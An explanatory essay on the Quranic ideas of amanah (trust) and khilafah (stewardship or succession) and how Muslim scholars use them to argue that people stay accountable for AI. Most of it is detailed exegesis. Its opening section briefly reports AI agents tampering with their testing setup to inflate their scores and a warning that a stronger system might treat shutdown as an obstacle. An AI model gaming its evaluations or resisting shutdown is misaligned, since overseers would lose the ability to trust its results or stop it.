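# Amanah and Khilafah as Grounds for Human Accountability over AI

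## What the two ideas are and how they enter debates about AI

Amanah and khilafah are Quranic ideas about the position of human beings in the world. Amanah means a trust, something one party places in another's care and for which the keeper must answer. Khilafah is the standing of human beings as deputies or successors on earth, and a person with that standing is a khalifah. The words have long been used in scriptural commentary, property law and political theory. Muslim scholars, institutions and journalists now also use them to argue that people remain answerable for the artificial intelligence they build and use.

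*Humility or Hubris*, an editorial in the Canadian Muslim Journal of 29 November 2026, makes a short version of that argument. The editors reason that because each of us answers for our own deeds, "we cannot hand moral responsibility ..." They were responding to the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. They welcome AI where it helps people act as responsible stewards of the earth, their translation of khalifah. They do not use the word amanah, although much of the writing on the subject pairs the two ideas.

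People already delegate work to AI, which raises the question of whether they can delegate responsibility too. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), a June paper for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation, lists some of the things AI systems now do: write code, evaluate job candidates, flag fraudulent transactions and identify human targets in Gaza and Ukraine. Some AI systems are agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. The Canadian editors cite a case that Christiano described, from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents tampered with their own testing setup to inflate their scores. He cautioned that a far more capable system might treat a shutdown switch as one more obstacle. If no person chose the tampering, it is not obvious who should answer for it.

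### Sources, traditions and authority

Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) counted 2.0 billion Muslims in 2020, about 26% of the world's population, in *Muslim population change*. RE:ONLINE's *Muslim worldview traditions* (2025), a British guide for religious education, briefly introduces Islam's two main textual sources, the Quran and the hadith. Muslims regard the Quran as the word of God. The hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Several scholarly disciplines developed around these texts. Tafsir is commentary on the Quran, and the scholars who write it are called exegetes. Theology deals with God's nature and with human action, including what makes a person responsible at all. Law, or fiqh, works out what people must do and what they owe when they cause damage. An argument about AI may take a verse from the Quran, the verse's meaning from tafsir, an account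 of a responsible agent from theology and a rule about compensation from law, so a reader can accept one part without accepting the rest.

Muslims also belong to different traditions. Pew Research Center's *Muslims* (2012) estimated that 87–90% of Muslims were Sunni and 10–13% were Shi'i. The Pluralism Project's *One Ummah with Many Views* explains that the two groups first divided over who should lead the community after Muhammad's death and what kind of authority that leader should have. Twelver Shi'is, the largest Shi'i group, recognise a line of twelve imams whom they regard as infallible interpreters of revelation. Sufism is a movement of devotion and mystical thought that crosses many of these divisions.

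No single authority speaks for all Muslims. The Oasis Center's *Who speaks for Muslims* describes many religious authorities with no common hierarchy. Many states have an official mufti, a scholar qualified to give a fatwa, or legal opinion on a specific point, but independent councils and websites issue fatwas too. Even the Twelver Shi'is, whose ordinary believers follow a senior jurist, have had several such jurists at once since 1961. Bodies such as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy and Al-Azhar's Islamic Research Academy are debating AI, but none can bind Muslims everywhere. "Islam holds that AI must…" is therefore shorthand for what particular scholars hold, so it helps to know which ones.

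### Four terms

Lane's Lexicon, under *أَمَانَةٌ*, gives amanah two senses relevant here: trustworthiness, and a thing committed to someone's care, such as a deposit. Money that a traveller leaves with a neighbour is amanah in the second sense. Islamic law has detailed rules for deposits. In the Shi'i version set out in Bayynat's *Deposits*, both parties must be sane and of legal age. A person who cannot keep the property safe may not accept it unless the owner knows this, in which case the keeper owes no compensation. So the keeper must judge honestly, before accepting the property, whether he can look after it.

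The Quran applies the word to far more than property. In verse 33:72, God offers "the trust" to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They refuse it, and the human being accepts it. Commentators disagree about what this trust was. Lane lists obedience, reason and religious duties among the interpretations, and according to WikiShia's *Al-Amana Verse*, Shi'i commentators include the imamate of Ali, Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law.

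Writers on AI move between the two senses, not always noticeably. In MuslimMatters' *Faith and Algorithms*, Abdus-Sami Hoda places human stewardship of technology under the heading of amanah, meaning a charge that people hold. He then uses the same word for the trustworthiness of a product and its makers when he praises Ansari Chat, an Islamic chatbot, because its developers published its code for others to inspect. A developer could be very trustworthy without that settling what humanity as a whole is entrusted with. *Reconstructing Artificial Intelligence Ethics through Qur'anic Values of Ihsan and Amanah*, published in the Malaysian journal *Quranica*, covers an even wider range, sorting the Quranic material on amanah into five themes, from human responsibility and government to honesty in transactions.

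A khalifah is someone who succeeds another person, as when someone takes over a shop after its owner retires, or who stands in for him, as when someone minds the shop while the owner is away. The English word "caliph", for the ruler who led the Muslim community after Muhammad, comes from the same term. The Quran applies it to Adam (2:30) and to David (38:26), and scholars dispute whether it there means God's deputy or only a successor. Writers on AI sometimes use the idea to address questions other than who is responsible. *Al-Istikhlāf Framework in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* pairs khalifah with *abd*, servant of God, chiefly to address the worry about what remains distinctive about human beings once machines can imitate reasoning and simulate empathy.

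Taklif means being subject to God's commands, and therefore to reward and punishment. A person under taklif is a mukallaf, in effect a morally accountable agent. According to WikiShia's *Religious Duty*, most Shi'i jurists hold that taklif begins at nine lunar years for girls and fifteen for boys. Some Iranian families and schools mark its beginning with a party called the Taklif Celebration. Once taklif begins, a girl has a duty to perform the daily prayers. Her five-year-old brother may copy her, but he does no wrong if he stops halfway.

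Besides age, jurists require sanity and the ability to perform the duty. *The Epistemology and Ethics of Taklif* (Alaghbri, 2020) explains the sanity requirement through the works of five jurists from the Ash'ari school of Sunni theology, who wrote between the tenth and fifteenth centuries. They understood taklif as a kind of speech from God to a person, which has to produce understanding in the hearer. They therefore excluded anyone unable to understand a command or to obey it knowingly and on purpose, including the insane. Theologians disagreed about the ability requirement. Ash'aris held that God can oblige people to do what is beyond their power, which Twelver Shi'is and the Mu'tazila, a rationalist school, denied.

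### The argument in four steps

Hoda makes the general argument from these terms in three sentences: human beings have stewardship of the earth, "including technology"; responsibility "cannot be outsourced to a machine"; and people therefore stay accountable for what AI does. Stated in full, the argument has four steps, each of which raises questions for a later section.

| Step | What is open to question | Section that tests it |
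|---|---|---|
| 1. Human beings hold a trust. | What the trust covers, and whether only humans can hold it | Does khalifah mean God's deputy or a successor?; The trust that the heavens and the earth refused; How the khalifah became a steward of the earth; Could an artificial being be a khalifah? |
| 2. A trustee must answer for the trust. | To whom, and for what | Authority as a trust, applied to those who control AI; Balance, waste and the resources that AI consumes |
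| 3. The trustee cannot transfer that answerability. | Whether delegation ever releases the person who delegates | Why accountability cannot be passed to someone else |
| 4. So human beings answer for AI. | Which people, and for which outcomes | What makers answer for when their creations act unexpectedly; Collective obligation and the risks of AI |

The first step is very general and the last is about one technology, so something has to connect them. In Hoda's version the words "including technology" do this, without further argument. AbuTaleb and colleagues take another route, through a hadith: "Every one of you is a shepherd and is responsible for his flock." Developers and executives, they argue, control systems that can shape the minds of billions, and this power makes them shepherds. Their version needs no view on what the heavens refused. It needs only the claim that power over others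 is a trust. The Canadian editors need even less, since they start from each person's accountability for his or her own deeds, and one may wonder whether the first step is doing any work for them. (The section "Does trusteeship add anything to ordinary accountability?" is about that doubt.)

The third step can rest on two different grounds. AbuTaleb and colleagues appeal to a fact about machines. They write that in Islamic law only a mukallaf can count as the direct or indirect cause of a harm, and that AI has no sentience, will or moral agency, so liability must fall on people. The Week's *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026) likewise denies that AI has intention or taklif. The editors in Canada appeal to a fact about persons, that each answers for his or her own deeds whoever else is involved. If a machine ever really were a mukallaf, only the second ground would still hold. The first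 ground also does not prevent a company from shifting responsibility to its customers, who are mukallafs just as its engineers are. Holding the company to account therefore requires the second ground or a separate rule for dividing responsibility among people.

The phrase "answer for" in the fourth step is also ambiguous. AbuTaleb and colleagues separate accountability before God from liability for material harm, and report that classical jurists allowed for either without the other. Someone who breaks a neighbour's jar by accident may owe its price without having sinned. The four steps leave unclear which kind applies when an AI system causes a loss that nobody intended, and whether the programmer, the deployer or the user must answer for it. AbuTaleb and colleagues decide who must answer according to how the harm came about.

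### Three conclusions that writers run together

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that people are answerable for AI. Many writers add that people must oversee AI, or that AI must not be autonomous, as if these were the same point. Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, check, correct and stop a system. AI autonomy means that the system decides or acts without a person approving each step, which does not by itself make it a moral agent.

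The three can vary separately. A shopkeeper who lets an AI agent issue refunds unsupervised, and who pays for every mistake, is answerable for the agent but does not oversee it. Technicians who can inspect and halt a fleet of agents at any moment, but approve none of the individual actions, oversee autonomous systems. If a bank clerk must click "approve" on every loan decision, the AI is not autonomous. But if the clerk has no idea how it reached its decisions, there is little oversight either, and the paperwork may leave everyone free of blame.

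AbuTaleb and colleagues defend a version of each conclusion, but on different grounds and with different scope. They base human liability on the law of compensation for harm and apply it to AI in general. For Muslim organisations that use AI in religious settings, they also propose formal oversight by committees of scholars and technical experts, who would evaluate the tools before use, monitor them and approve updates. Their prohibition on autonomy is narrower still. AI must not issue fatwas independently, though it may pass on settled rulings and help scholars with research. They reach this rule mainly by weighing benefits, such as guidance for Muslims who have no scholar nearby, against harms, such as plausible misapplications of the law. They also appeal to answerability, because in their view a fatwa needs an author who can explain the reasoning and bear liability for it. That argument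 concerns a particular religious office, however, and would not obviously stop an AI agent from scheduling deliveries.

The Canadian editorial moves faster, calling for safeguards directly after the sentence about moral responsibility. These include independent safety audits and global limits on superintelligence, meaning systems that would outthink humans in every area. Audits are a form of oversight, while the limits would restrict what anyone may build. Neither demand follows just from the fact that people will have to answer for AI. The editors need a further premise, perhaps that whoever must answer for a thing has to keep enough control over it to prevent the worst outcomes.

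## Does khalifah mean God's deputy or a successor?

Writers who hold that God gave human beings a trust often begin from Quran 2:30, in which God tells the angels that he will place a khalifah on earth. Many English versions translate the word as "vicegerent", an old word for a deputy, so their readers may not notice that its meaning is disputed. The Arabic root, kh-l-f, has to do with coming after someone. God does not say whom the khalifah will come after or stand in for. Some commentators say it is God, while others say it is earlier inhabitants of the earth or the previous generation.

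The choice between these meanings matters for accountability. A deputy has a mandate from a principal and must account to that principal for how he used it. A successor only comes after someone else, so God may still judge his behavior, but he holds no authority on God's behalf.

### The angels' objection

The angels do not welcome the news, in an exchange that *Adam and the names* (Hussain, 2024) translates in full. They ask whether God will put on earth someone who will "spread corruption" and "shed blood", while they themselves glorify him. God replies that he knows what they do not. He then teaches Adam "the names, all of them", and shows the angels whatever bears those names. When God asks the angels for the names, they cannot give them, but Adam can.

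If the khalifah is God's own deputy, it is unclear why the angels expect him to shed blood. Fadzli Adam's *The Concept of Khilafah According to Selected Sunni and Shiʿi Qur'anic Commentaries* (2001) describes two kinds of report available to al-Tabari (d. 923), whose commentary preserves many earlier opinions. In one, the early scholar al-Hasan al-Basri identifies the khalifah with Adam's children, who succeed their father and then one another. Some of those children will kill, so the angels are right about the khalifah. In the other, which goes back to the Prophet's Companions Ibn Abbas and Ibn Mas'ud, God tells the angels that the khalifah will have offspring who envy and kill each other. The killers are then Adam's offspring, and the khalifah is Adam himself. Al-Tabari concluded that God here means "My vicegerent who shall represent Me in judging among My creatures."

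He reconciled the reports by noting that the angels ask about "one who" will do harm without calling that person the khalifah, so the harm could come from others among Adam's descendants. God's deputies would then be Adam and whoever takes his place in obeying God and judging justly. This reading protects the dignity of the office, but it also means that a murderer never held it.

### Successors to the jinn, and to one another

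Many exegetes told a story to explain whom Adam replaced. The jinn, unseen beings with wills of their own, once lived on earth and fought until God sent an army of angels against them. The angels killed many and chased the rest to distant parts, and God then created Adam. Tlili (2012) recounts this version in *Animals in the Qur'an*. It would explain the angels' objection, since they had already seen the jinn ruin the earth. Mujahid ibn Jabr (d. 721) and Muqatil ibn Sulayman (d. 767), two of the earliest commentators, broadly shared this view. According to Liew, in *Sunni Tafsīr Commentaries on the Qurʾanic Term Khalīfah*, early exegetes like them identified the khalifah with Adam and humankind, who had succeeded the jinn or the angels.

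Ibn Zayd, an eighth-century exegete, held instead that nobody had lived on earth before Adam, so succession could only start with Adam's children. Ibn Kathir (d. 1373) also understood khalifah mainly as peoples succeeding one another, generation after generation. Khalifah is singular, but al-Zamakhshari (d. 1144), a specialist in Arabic grammar and rhetoric, explained that it can include Adam's descendants, because Arabs use the name of an ancestor for his whole tribe, as when "Hashim" means the clan of Hashim.

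The best evidence for succession comes from verses that use the plural of khalifah. In 10:14 God tells his audience that he made them successors in the land after earlier generations, "to see how ye would behave". In 6:165 he has made people successors and raised some above others to test them in what he gave them. In 35:39 the same status comes with a warning that whoever disbelieves will bear the consequences. Verses 7:69 and 7:74 remind the peoples of Ad and Thamud whom they succeeded. Al-Tabari used 10:14 to explain 2:30. Tlili points out that the successors in such passages owe God gratitude and obedience and that he is testing them, so their status is hardly a promotion.

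Rudi Paret, a German scholar of the Quran, concluded in 1970 that succession fits every Quranic use of khalifah, but this may be too simple. Ghaffar (2026), in *History and political Theology*, compares the Quranic khalifah with Syriac Christian ideas of a king who rules in another's place, and finds that the Quran rejects the replacement of believing individuals or groups by new ones. This finding would count against a general theory of history in which each community replaces the last. It is a weaker objection to reading khalifah as "successor" in verses such as 7:69, where the people who disappeared had rejected their prophet.

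### David, the difficult case

The singular occurs once more, in 38:26, where God makes David a khalifah on earth and tells him to judge between people in truth and not to follow his desires. Paret thought the word describes David simply as the successor of an earlier king, probably Saul, and does not itself mean "ruler", although David was one. Al-Tabari similarly took David to have replaced the previous prophet as leader of the people, while Ibn Kathir read the verse as an instruction to everyone in power.

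Shehzad Saleem, following the Pakistani scholar Javed Ahmad Ghamidi, draws the opposite lesson in *The Baseless Doctrine of Vicegerency of Man*. He argues that khalifah came to mean a person vested with authority, regardless of who held it before, just as the Arabic word for "heir" can simply mean "owner". If all human beings were already God's deputies, he says, God would have no reason to single out King David for the rank. He adds that in Qur'an 24:55 God promises to make the believers khalifahs, which would be odd if they were born khalifahs.

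Those two points are good, but a third, about 7:69, is weaker. Saleem argues that the people of Ad cannot have been successors of Noah's people, because centuries and many other nations lay between them. But the verse places Ad "after" Noah's people, which doesn't require that they came immediately after. The order to David doesn't settle what his title meant either, since God may tell a successor to judge fairly just as he may tell a deputy.

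### How the caliph's title entered the commentaries

Historians have asked how far the caliph's political title influenced the reading of scripture. In a 1988 article that Tlili describes at length, Wadad al-Qadi found that the earliest exegetes gave khalifah five meanings. Three were varieties of succeeding or replacing, the fourth was inhabiting and cultivating the earth, and the fifth was governing. Succeeding and replacing dominated, and only Sufyan al-Thawri (d. 778) clearly favoured governing. Al-Qadi dated the cultivating sense to the middle of the Umayyad dynasty (661–750) and the governing sense to the dynasty's last years or just afterwards, and she connected both with the growth of complex cities such as Basra and Kufa. She argued that neither sense has any basis in the word's root, so their supporters had to argue from context alone.

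The historians Patricia Crone and Martin Hinds disagreed with Paret. They saw a link between the Quranic word and the caliph's office, and they cited exegetes who had not read the word his way. Tlili replies that most of those exegetes wrote when the caliphate was already a political reality, so their readings are poor evidence of what the word meant to its first hearers.

Han Hsien Liew's *The Caliphate of Adam* (2016) covers the later period, examining Sunni commentaries from al-Tabari to Ibn Kathir in chronological order, alongside legal and theological works on the caliphate. Liew found that al-Tabari brought political vocabulary into the discussion but still explained khalifah as a successor. Al-Tabari wrote that the supreme ruler is called khalifah "because he replaces the one who was before him." From the twelfth century, however, a group that included al-Baghawi (d. 1122), al-Razi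 (d. 1209) and al-Qurtubi (d. 1272) described Adam as *khalifat Allah*, "deputy of God", a title that caliphs had used for themselves. They gave Adam duties such as carrying out God's rulings and punishments. Liew noted that these duties closely resemble those in standard definitions of the caliph's office, such as the one by the jurist al-Mawardi.

Al-Qurtubi went furthest, calling 2:30 the basis for appointing a ruler whom people must hear and obey, and inserting a whole legal discussion of the caliphate at that point in his commentary. Ibn Kathir later copied a shortened version, although he preferred to take the khalifah as humankind in general. Liew thinks the language of law and politics passed easily into tafsir because the same scholars were well versed in both. He does not accuse them of twisting scripture to please a ruler, which would have ruined a commentator's reputation.

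The Andalusian exegete Ibn Atiyya (d. 1147) made the most explicit objection to reading "deputy of God" into the Quran. Al-Baydawi (d. 1286) accepted the phrase but confined it to prophets, who mediate between God and ordinary people, so Adam held the rank as the first prophet and not as the first man. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) had earlier set no such limit. Even for al-Razi and al-Qurtubi, the deputy's task was to rule over mukallafs, people already under God's commands. Tlili stresses that this is far from a mandate over the whole earth, an idea that won general acceptance only by the end of the nineteenth century.

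Al-Tabari's phrase "My vicegerent" complicates the twelfth-century date, since he died two centuries before al-Baghawi. Separating the idea of deputyship from the title is the best way to reconcile the findings. Al-Tabari already knew the idea that Adam judged on God's behalf, as one interpretation among several. Liew's twelfth-century date applies to the use of the caliph's own title in commentary on this verse, together with the caliph's list of duties. Deputyship is therefore not a modern invention, though classical commentators did not all take it for granted as the plain sense.

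### A Twelver Shi'i reading

Some Twelver Shi'i scholars accept deputyship in a strong form. *The Thematic Domain of Human Succession from God* (Aryan and Mostashreq, 2025), an article from a research institute in Qom, argues that 2:30 makes human beings successors of God in both "existential and legislative matters", roughly the workings of the created world and matters of religious law. Its two reasons are that God announces the appointment in general terms and that a successor's attributes ought to resemble those of the one he succeeds.

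The second reason sets a much higher standard, since most people will fall short if a khalifah has to resemble God in some respect. *The Representative Of Allah On Earth*, a Shi'i text on human virtues, accepts that the word literally means a successor, but treats representing God as the highest perfection a human being can reach. On that view, a person is born with the capacity to become God's representative but may never do so.

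### What the names were for

God answers the angels largely by teaching Adam the names, so a theory of the khalifah has to explain this lesson. Western scholars have usually connected the names with Genesis 2, where Adam names the animals. Ibn Ashur, a twentieth-century Tunisian commentator, doubted that knowing a list of creatures would prove Adam worthy and suggested that God had given him the ability to use language, though on this reading too, Adam qualifies by what he knows.

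Hussain finds this unsatisfying. The angels asked about killing, and Adam's knowledge of names doesn't answer their question, particularly as God had taught the names to Adam and not to the angels. Also, when God displays "them" and asks for "their" names, the Arabic pronoun is a masculine plural that normally refers to rational beings, not to cattle and birds. Finally, God tells the angels that he knows what they have been hiding, although on the usual account they seem to have hidden nothing.

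Hussain proposes that God introduced Adam to his future descendants, above all the righteous ones. On this reading, the angels predicted correctly about some human beings and hid what they knew about the rest. Adam answers their objection by presenting the good people to them. "Names" would here mean identities or characters, and Hussain finds parallels for this use elsewhere in the Quran. The interpretation has early support. Ibn Zayd held that the names were those of Adam's offspring, and al-Tabari preferred to include the angels' names as well. Hussain also cites rabbinic stories, including one in the Babylonian Talmud in which God shows Adam every generation and its sages.

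The pronoun rules out a list made up only of animals, but not a list of everything, people included. Hussain allows that Adam may have learned the names of other creatures too. His better argument is that his reading makes God's answer fit the angels' question. If he is right, God defends the decision to create human beings by pointing to how some of them will behave, which is consistent with the test of conduct in 10:14. This does not prove that khalifah means "successor", and Hussain himself still translates it as "vicegerent".

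### Idris's case against deputyship

Ja'far Sheikh Idris (1931–2025), a Sudanese philosopher, argued in a 1990 article in the *Journal of Islamic Studies* that humans are not God's vicegerents. *Is Man the Vicegerent of God?*, a retelling of his argument on islam.wiki, presents it as a response to sweeping modern claims about human authority and the right to remake the world.

The islam.wiki argument against reading khalifah as God's deputy begins with the word's root, which does not suggest sovereignty or a divine mandate. Nearly all the verses that use the plural are about one people following another. David is an exception, but his was a specific, conditional commission to one king, so it cannot show that everybody holds the same post. The last point concerns the angels, who were alarmed that the khalifah would bring corruption. They would have had little reason to expect this from a being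 who would govern with God's authority. Their worry makes more sense if they were hearing about a powerful creature with free will.

This last step is open to doubt, because principals do appoint people who abuse their office, and onlookers may protest for that reason. The retelling also overstates how much the classical commentators agreed. It credits al-Tabari with the successor readings but omits his passage on "My vicegerent". The points about the root and the plural verses are much harder to answer.

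A theological objection often accompanies the linguistic one. Rabbani, who rejects deputyship, quotes Abdul Rahman Kilani's argument that a khalifah takes over when someone is absent or dead, and God is neither, so Adam must have been the khalifah of the jinn. The premise seems too strict, because an ambassador can represent a king who is alive and present. Rabbani also notes that some scholars who call man God's deputy mean only that he is responsible for carrying out God's commands. In that sense a deputy differs very little from any mukallaf, and much of the disagreement disappears.

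The strongest reply to Idris's side comes from Chauki Lazhar, an Islamic studies scholar in Qatar. According to Mehdi Berriah's 2024 review, Lazhar argues in *Vicegerency in Islamic Thought and Scripture* (2023) that succession is too ordinary to explain why God would summon the angels to announce it, since other creatures had reproduced and replaced their dead long before Adam. He concludes that the announcement must concern a function peculiar to human beings, and that the names show they are fit for it. Lazhar also rejects the charge that the Egyptian reformer Muhammad Abduh and his disciple Rashid Rida invented deputyship around 1900, citing many sayings about it attributed to the Prophet and to the first generations of Muslims.

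His argument is strong against the generational reading. It is weaker against the story of the jinn, because one kind of creature replacing another after a catastrophe might well merit an announcement. Even if 2:30 does introduce something special about human beings, it could be their freedom to obey or disobey, as Idris's side maintains, without God having deputised them to do anything. Lazhar himself limits the office. He denies that people represent God when they settle the earth and use its resources, since God never needed to do either, and describes the human task as ethical.

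On the whole, the evidence favours "successor" as the basic meaning of khalifah. "God's deputy" is an old inference from the scene with the angels, and a believer can reasonably draw it, but it needs support from outside the word itself.

### What each reading can support

| Reading of khalifah | Commentators who held or reported it | What it implies for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Successor to the jinn or angels | Mujahid, Muqatil | Human beings hold a place that others held before them, and others have lost it through misconduct |
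| Successor to earlier generations | al-Hasan al-Basri, Ibn Kathir | Each generation faces God's test of its conduct |
| Person in authority | Sufyan al-Thawri; Ghamidi and Saleem today | Those who have power over people must use it justly |
| Deputy of God | al-Tabari (one of his explanations), al-Razi, al-Qurtubi | The deputy must keep to the terms that God has set |

Suppose a landowner goes abroad and leaves a manager in charge of a farm. The manager may hire workers and sell the harvest because the owner has authorised him to, and he does wrong if he exceeds his instructions. Now suppose the owner instead evicts a tenant for neglect and lets the farm to a new one for a trial year. The new tenant acts for himself and cannot sign contracts in the owner's name, but at the end of the year the owner will judge him too. Quran 10:14 puts people in the new tenant's position.

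So the claim that people must answer for what they do with AI can hold even if Idris is right. The Canadian editors' appeal to each person's own deeds applies fully to a successor. Hoda's idea of stewardship over technology requires a broader mandate that covers machines, which the classical commentators did not provide even when they spoke of God's deputy. Al-Razi's deputy governs people, so a modern counterpart would be someone whose AI system affects the people under his authority.

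Deputyship raises a further problem for holding wrongdoers to account. If al-Tabari's deputies are only those who obey God and judge justly, then an executive who knowingly releases a dangerous AI system is not a deputy. He is also not one if representing God is a perfection that few people reach. He is still accountable, but as a mukallaf who broke a command, not as a khalifah. An argument that uses deputyship to cover everyone who builds or uses AI must therefore treat all human beings, good and bad, as deputies, as al-Ghazali and the modern writers do. The successor readings don't raise this problem, because careless and corrupt people succeed their predecessors just as righteous people do.

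## The trust that the heavens and the earth refused

The word amanah appears in none of the khalifah verses, so writers who claim that humanity holds a trust turn to the end of the Quran's thirty-third chapter. In 33:72, God offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear. Human beings carry it, and God calls them unjust and ignorant. According to 33:73, God will punish hypocrites and idolaters and turn in mercy to believers, men and women alike. God does not say what the trust was or when he offered it, and commentators have argued over nearly every clause.

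### The offer, the refusal and the reproach

The oldest explanations describe an offer with terms that could be accepted or declined. In a report from Ibn Abbas that Ibn Kathir's *Tafsir* preserves, God offered obligations to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, with reward if they fulfilled them and punishment if they failed. They declined out of respect for God's religion and fear that they could not live up to it, and meant no disobedience. In a second report, Adam asked what the trust involved, heard the same terms and accepted it.

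Refusing God usually counts as rebellion in the Quran, so exegetes had to explain why the heavens and the earth were not rebelling when they refused the trust. Iblis, the Quran's Satan, also refused God when he would not bow to Adam. According to *The Elected from the words of the elite* (al-Qahwaji, 2024), an Arabic survey of commentary on the verse, al-Razi saw two differences between these refusals. God ordered Iblis to bow but only offered the trust to the heavens and the earth. Iblis also refused out of pride, while the heavens and the earth refused because they thought themselves too small.

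The meaning of the next clause depends on the verb *hamala*, "to carry", which most readers take to mean that the human being accepted the trust. *Trust denotes Imamate*, a compilation of Shi'i reports and opinions, includes a different reading, in which "carrying" a trust means keeping it for oneself and failing to return it. On this reading, the heavens refused to betray the trust, but the human being betrayed it. This would explain why God reproaches him, but it would also mean that the verse does not describe humanity agreeing to anything.

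Commentators also disagree about who "the human being" is. Al-Qahwaji lists Adam, people in general, unbelievers and hypocrites, and Cain. The Cain interpretation comes from a story told by the early exegete al-Suddi. Before travelling to Mecca, Adam asked the sky, the earth and the mountains to look after his son, and they all refused. Cain agreed, and Adam came home to find that Cain had killed his brother.

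Ibn Abbas took the reproach to mean that Adam underestimated God's command. Muhammad Asad, a twentieth-century translator of the Quran, followed al-Zamakhshari in reading it as blame for failing to measure up to the trust after taking it up. He added that this applies to the human race but not necessarily to every individual. Ahmad Yar Khan Naeemi's *Tafseer-e-Naeemi*, a South Asian commentary, treats the two adjectives as affectionate, as if God were fondly amazed that such a weak creature had volunteered. Affection is hard to reconcile with 33:73, where hypocrites and idolaters face punishment. Asad's reading fits that verse better, because there God separates people by what they did with the trust. Even the believers receive mercy where one might expect a reward. *He Who Obeys Allah and His Apostle Achieves a Mighty Success*, a modern Shi'i commentary, suggests that this is because believers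 fear their own faults most.

### What the trust was

Most commentators identify the trust with religious duties. IslamQA, a website that publishes fatwas, attributes this view to Ibn Abbas, al-Hasan al-Basri, Mujahid and many others. Some early authorities named specific duties. Zayd ibn Aslam listed prayer, fasting and the full wash that Islamic law requires after sex, while Ubayy ibn Ka'b counted a woman's chastity as part of the trust. Ibn Kathir saw no contradiction, since all these views refer to taklif, or religious obligation, with its commands, rewards and punishments. Al-Tabari read the word more broadly, reasoning that because God had not specified one kind of trust, it must cover what people entrust to one another as well as what they owe to God.

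Al-Tabari's reading is the most useful for writers on AI because it includes what people entrust to one another as well as religious duties. Under this reading, an AI company that receives patients' records from a hospital holds part of the trust. If the trust consists only of religious duties, a writer must first find one that applies to the case, such as the duty not to harm others.

Asad looked instead to the faculties that make duties possible. In his translation, God offers "the trust [of reason and volition]". He took this identification from Lane's Lexicon and dismissed the classical explanations as laborious. The Egyptian preacher al-Sha'rawi similarly called it the trust of choice, because people can believe or disbelieve, obey or disobey, while everything else in the universe follows God's laws. This reading explains well why only human beings carry the trust. But it is awkward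 if the offer really took place, because heavens that can weigh and decline an offer already seem to have reason and will. Asad can avoid this problem because he calls the passage a parable.

Many Twelver Shi'i scholars identify the trust with *wilayah*, the divinely guided authority of Ali and the imams after him. *Trust denotes Imamate* cites sayings in support from the fifth and sixth imams, Muhammad al-Baqir and Ja'far al-Sadiq. Some of these sayings connect 33:72 with 4:58, where God commands people to return trusts to their owners. The imams took this command as an instruction to each imam to hand the office to his rightful successor. According to WikiShia, the Iranian exegete Tabataba'i (d. 1981) understood the trust more broadly, as God's own guardianship over people who perfect themselves through true belief and good deeds, with the authority of the Prophet's family as one instance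 of it. Shi'i opinion varies, and the twelfth-century exegete al-Tabrisi accepted the reading about religious duties. The Shi'i reading has little direct bearing on technology, but it raises the question of whether people who exercise power had a right to it in the first place.

### A real offer or a parable?

Al-Shanqiti, a twentieth-century Mauritanian scholar, held that the offer, the refusal and the fear all happened. He argued that readers must keep to the plain meaning of scripture unless evidence requires another reading, and he saw none here. The Quran describes stones that fall from fear of God (2:74) and things that praise God in ways people do not understand (17:44). In one hadith, a palm trunk moans when the Prophet stops preaching beside it. God could therefore have given mountains an awareness that people cannot detect.

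Al-Qaffal, whom al-Qurtubi quotes, compared 33:72 with 59:21, where God imagines sending the Quran down on a mountain and says he makes such comparisons so that people will reflect. On his reading, 33:72 means that God's law, with its rewards and punishments, would weigh heavily even on the heavens and the earth if they could be subject to it. *Zemahşerî Tefsirinde Emanet Âyeti*, a Turkish article, traces this metaphorical reading to three scholars who died in the first half of the tenth century, al-Zajjaj, al-Maturidi and al-Nahhas. It credits al-Zamakhshari with the strongest case for the reading, though not a flawless one. Ibn Ashur compared the scene to someone offering a thing to a group of people until one of them takes it. He took the image to mean that human beings, unlike mountains, are suited to the trust.

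Al-Shanqiti's examples show that a Muslim reader can take the offer literally but not that he must, and in 59:21 the mountain is plainly hypothetical. Abul A'la Mawdudi's *Tafheem-ul-Quran*, a widely read twentieth-century commentary from South Asia, leaves open whether the offer was literal, which seems right.

### An acceptance that nobody remembers

Even if the offer was real and Adam accepted it, people alive today did not, and a person is not normally bound by what his grandfather agreed to do. If Ibn Ashur is right, nobody agreed to anything. Akram Nadwi writes in *The Meaning of "Indeed, We Offered the Trust to the Heavens and the Earth"* that God left humanity as free to decline as the other creatures. But al-Qurtubi also reports the opinion that God gave a choice only to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, and imposed the trust on human beings.

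Quran 7:172 offers one classical answer. God brings forth the descendants of the children of Adam and asks them, "Am I not your Lord?" They testify that he is. He explains that this is so no one can plead ignorance on the Day of Resurrection or, as 7:173 adds, blame idolatrous ancestors. According to *Covenant and Covenants in the Qur'an* (Lumbard 2015), most exegetes placed the scene before the present world began, with the spirits of all future people assembled. If so, each person testified for himself and does not depend on Adam's word. Wadad al-Qadi, a historian who studied the early meanings of khalifah, called 33:72 "a consort to the Verse of the Covenant" (7:172), as quoted in *The Human Was Created Out of Haste* (Reynolds 2021).

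Nobody remembers testifying, however. Al-Maturidi objected that such a scene fails as a warning if people cannot recall it, as Harvey reports in *Primordial Human Nature (fiṭra)*. Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350) similarly argued that witnesses have to remember what they saw. In his view, the proof against people comes from the messengers God sent and the natural disposition he created in everyone. Even Ibn Ajiba (d. 1809), a Moroccan Sufi who accepted that a covenant was made before this world, conceded that it could not convict anyone by itself, because the spirits forgot it when they entered their bodies and prophets had to remind them.

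Other scholars set the scene in ordinary life. One reading, which the Mu'tazili exegete al-Jishumi (d. 1101) approved, treats God's question and the answer as a poetic account of how a child grows into a responsible adult, thinks about how wonderfully he is made and so comes to believe in his maker. Tabataba'i likewise placed the testimony in this world. Reynolds replies that many people look at nature and draw no such conclusion, which leaves it unclear how they joined the covenant. He also doubts that "covenant" is the right word, since God promises nothing in return.

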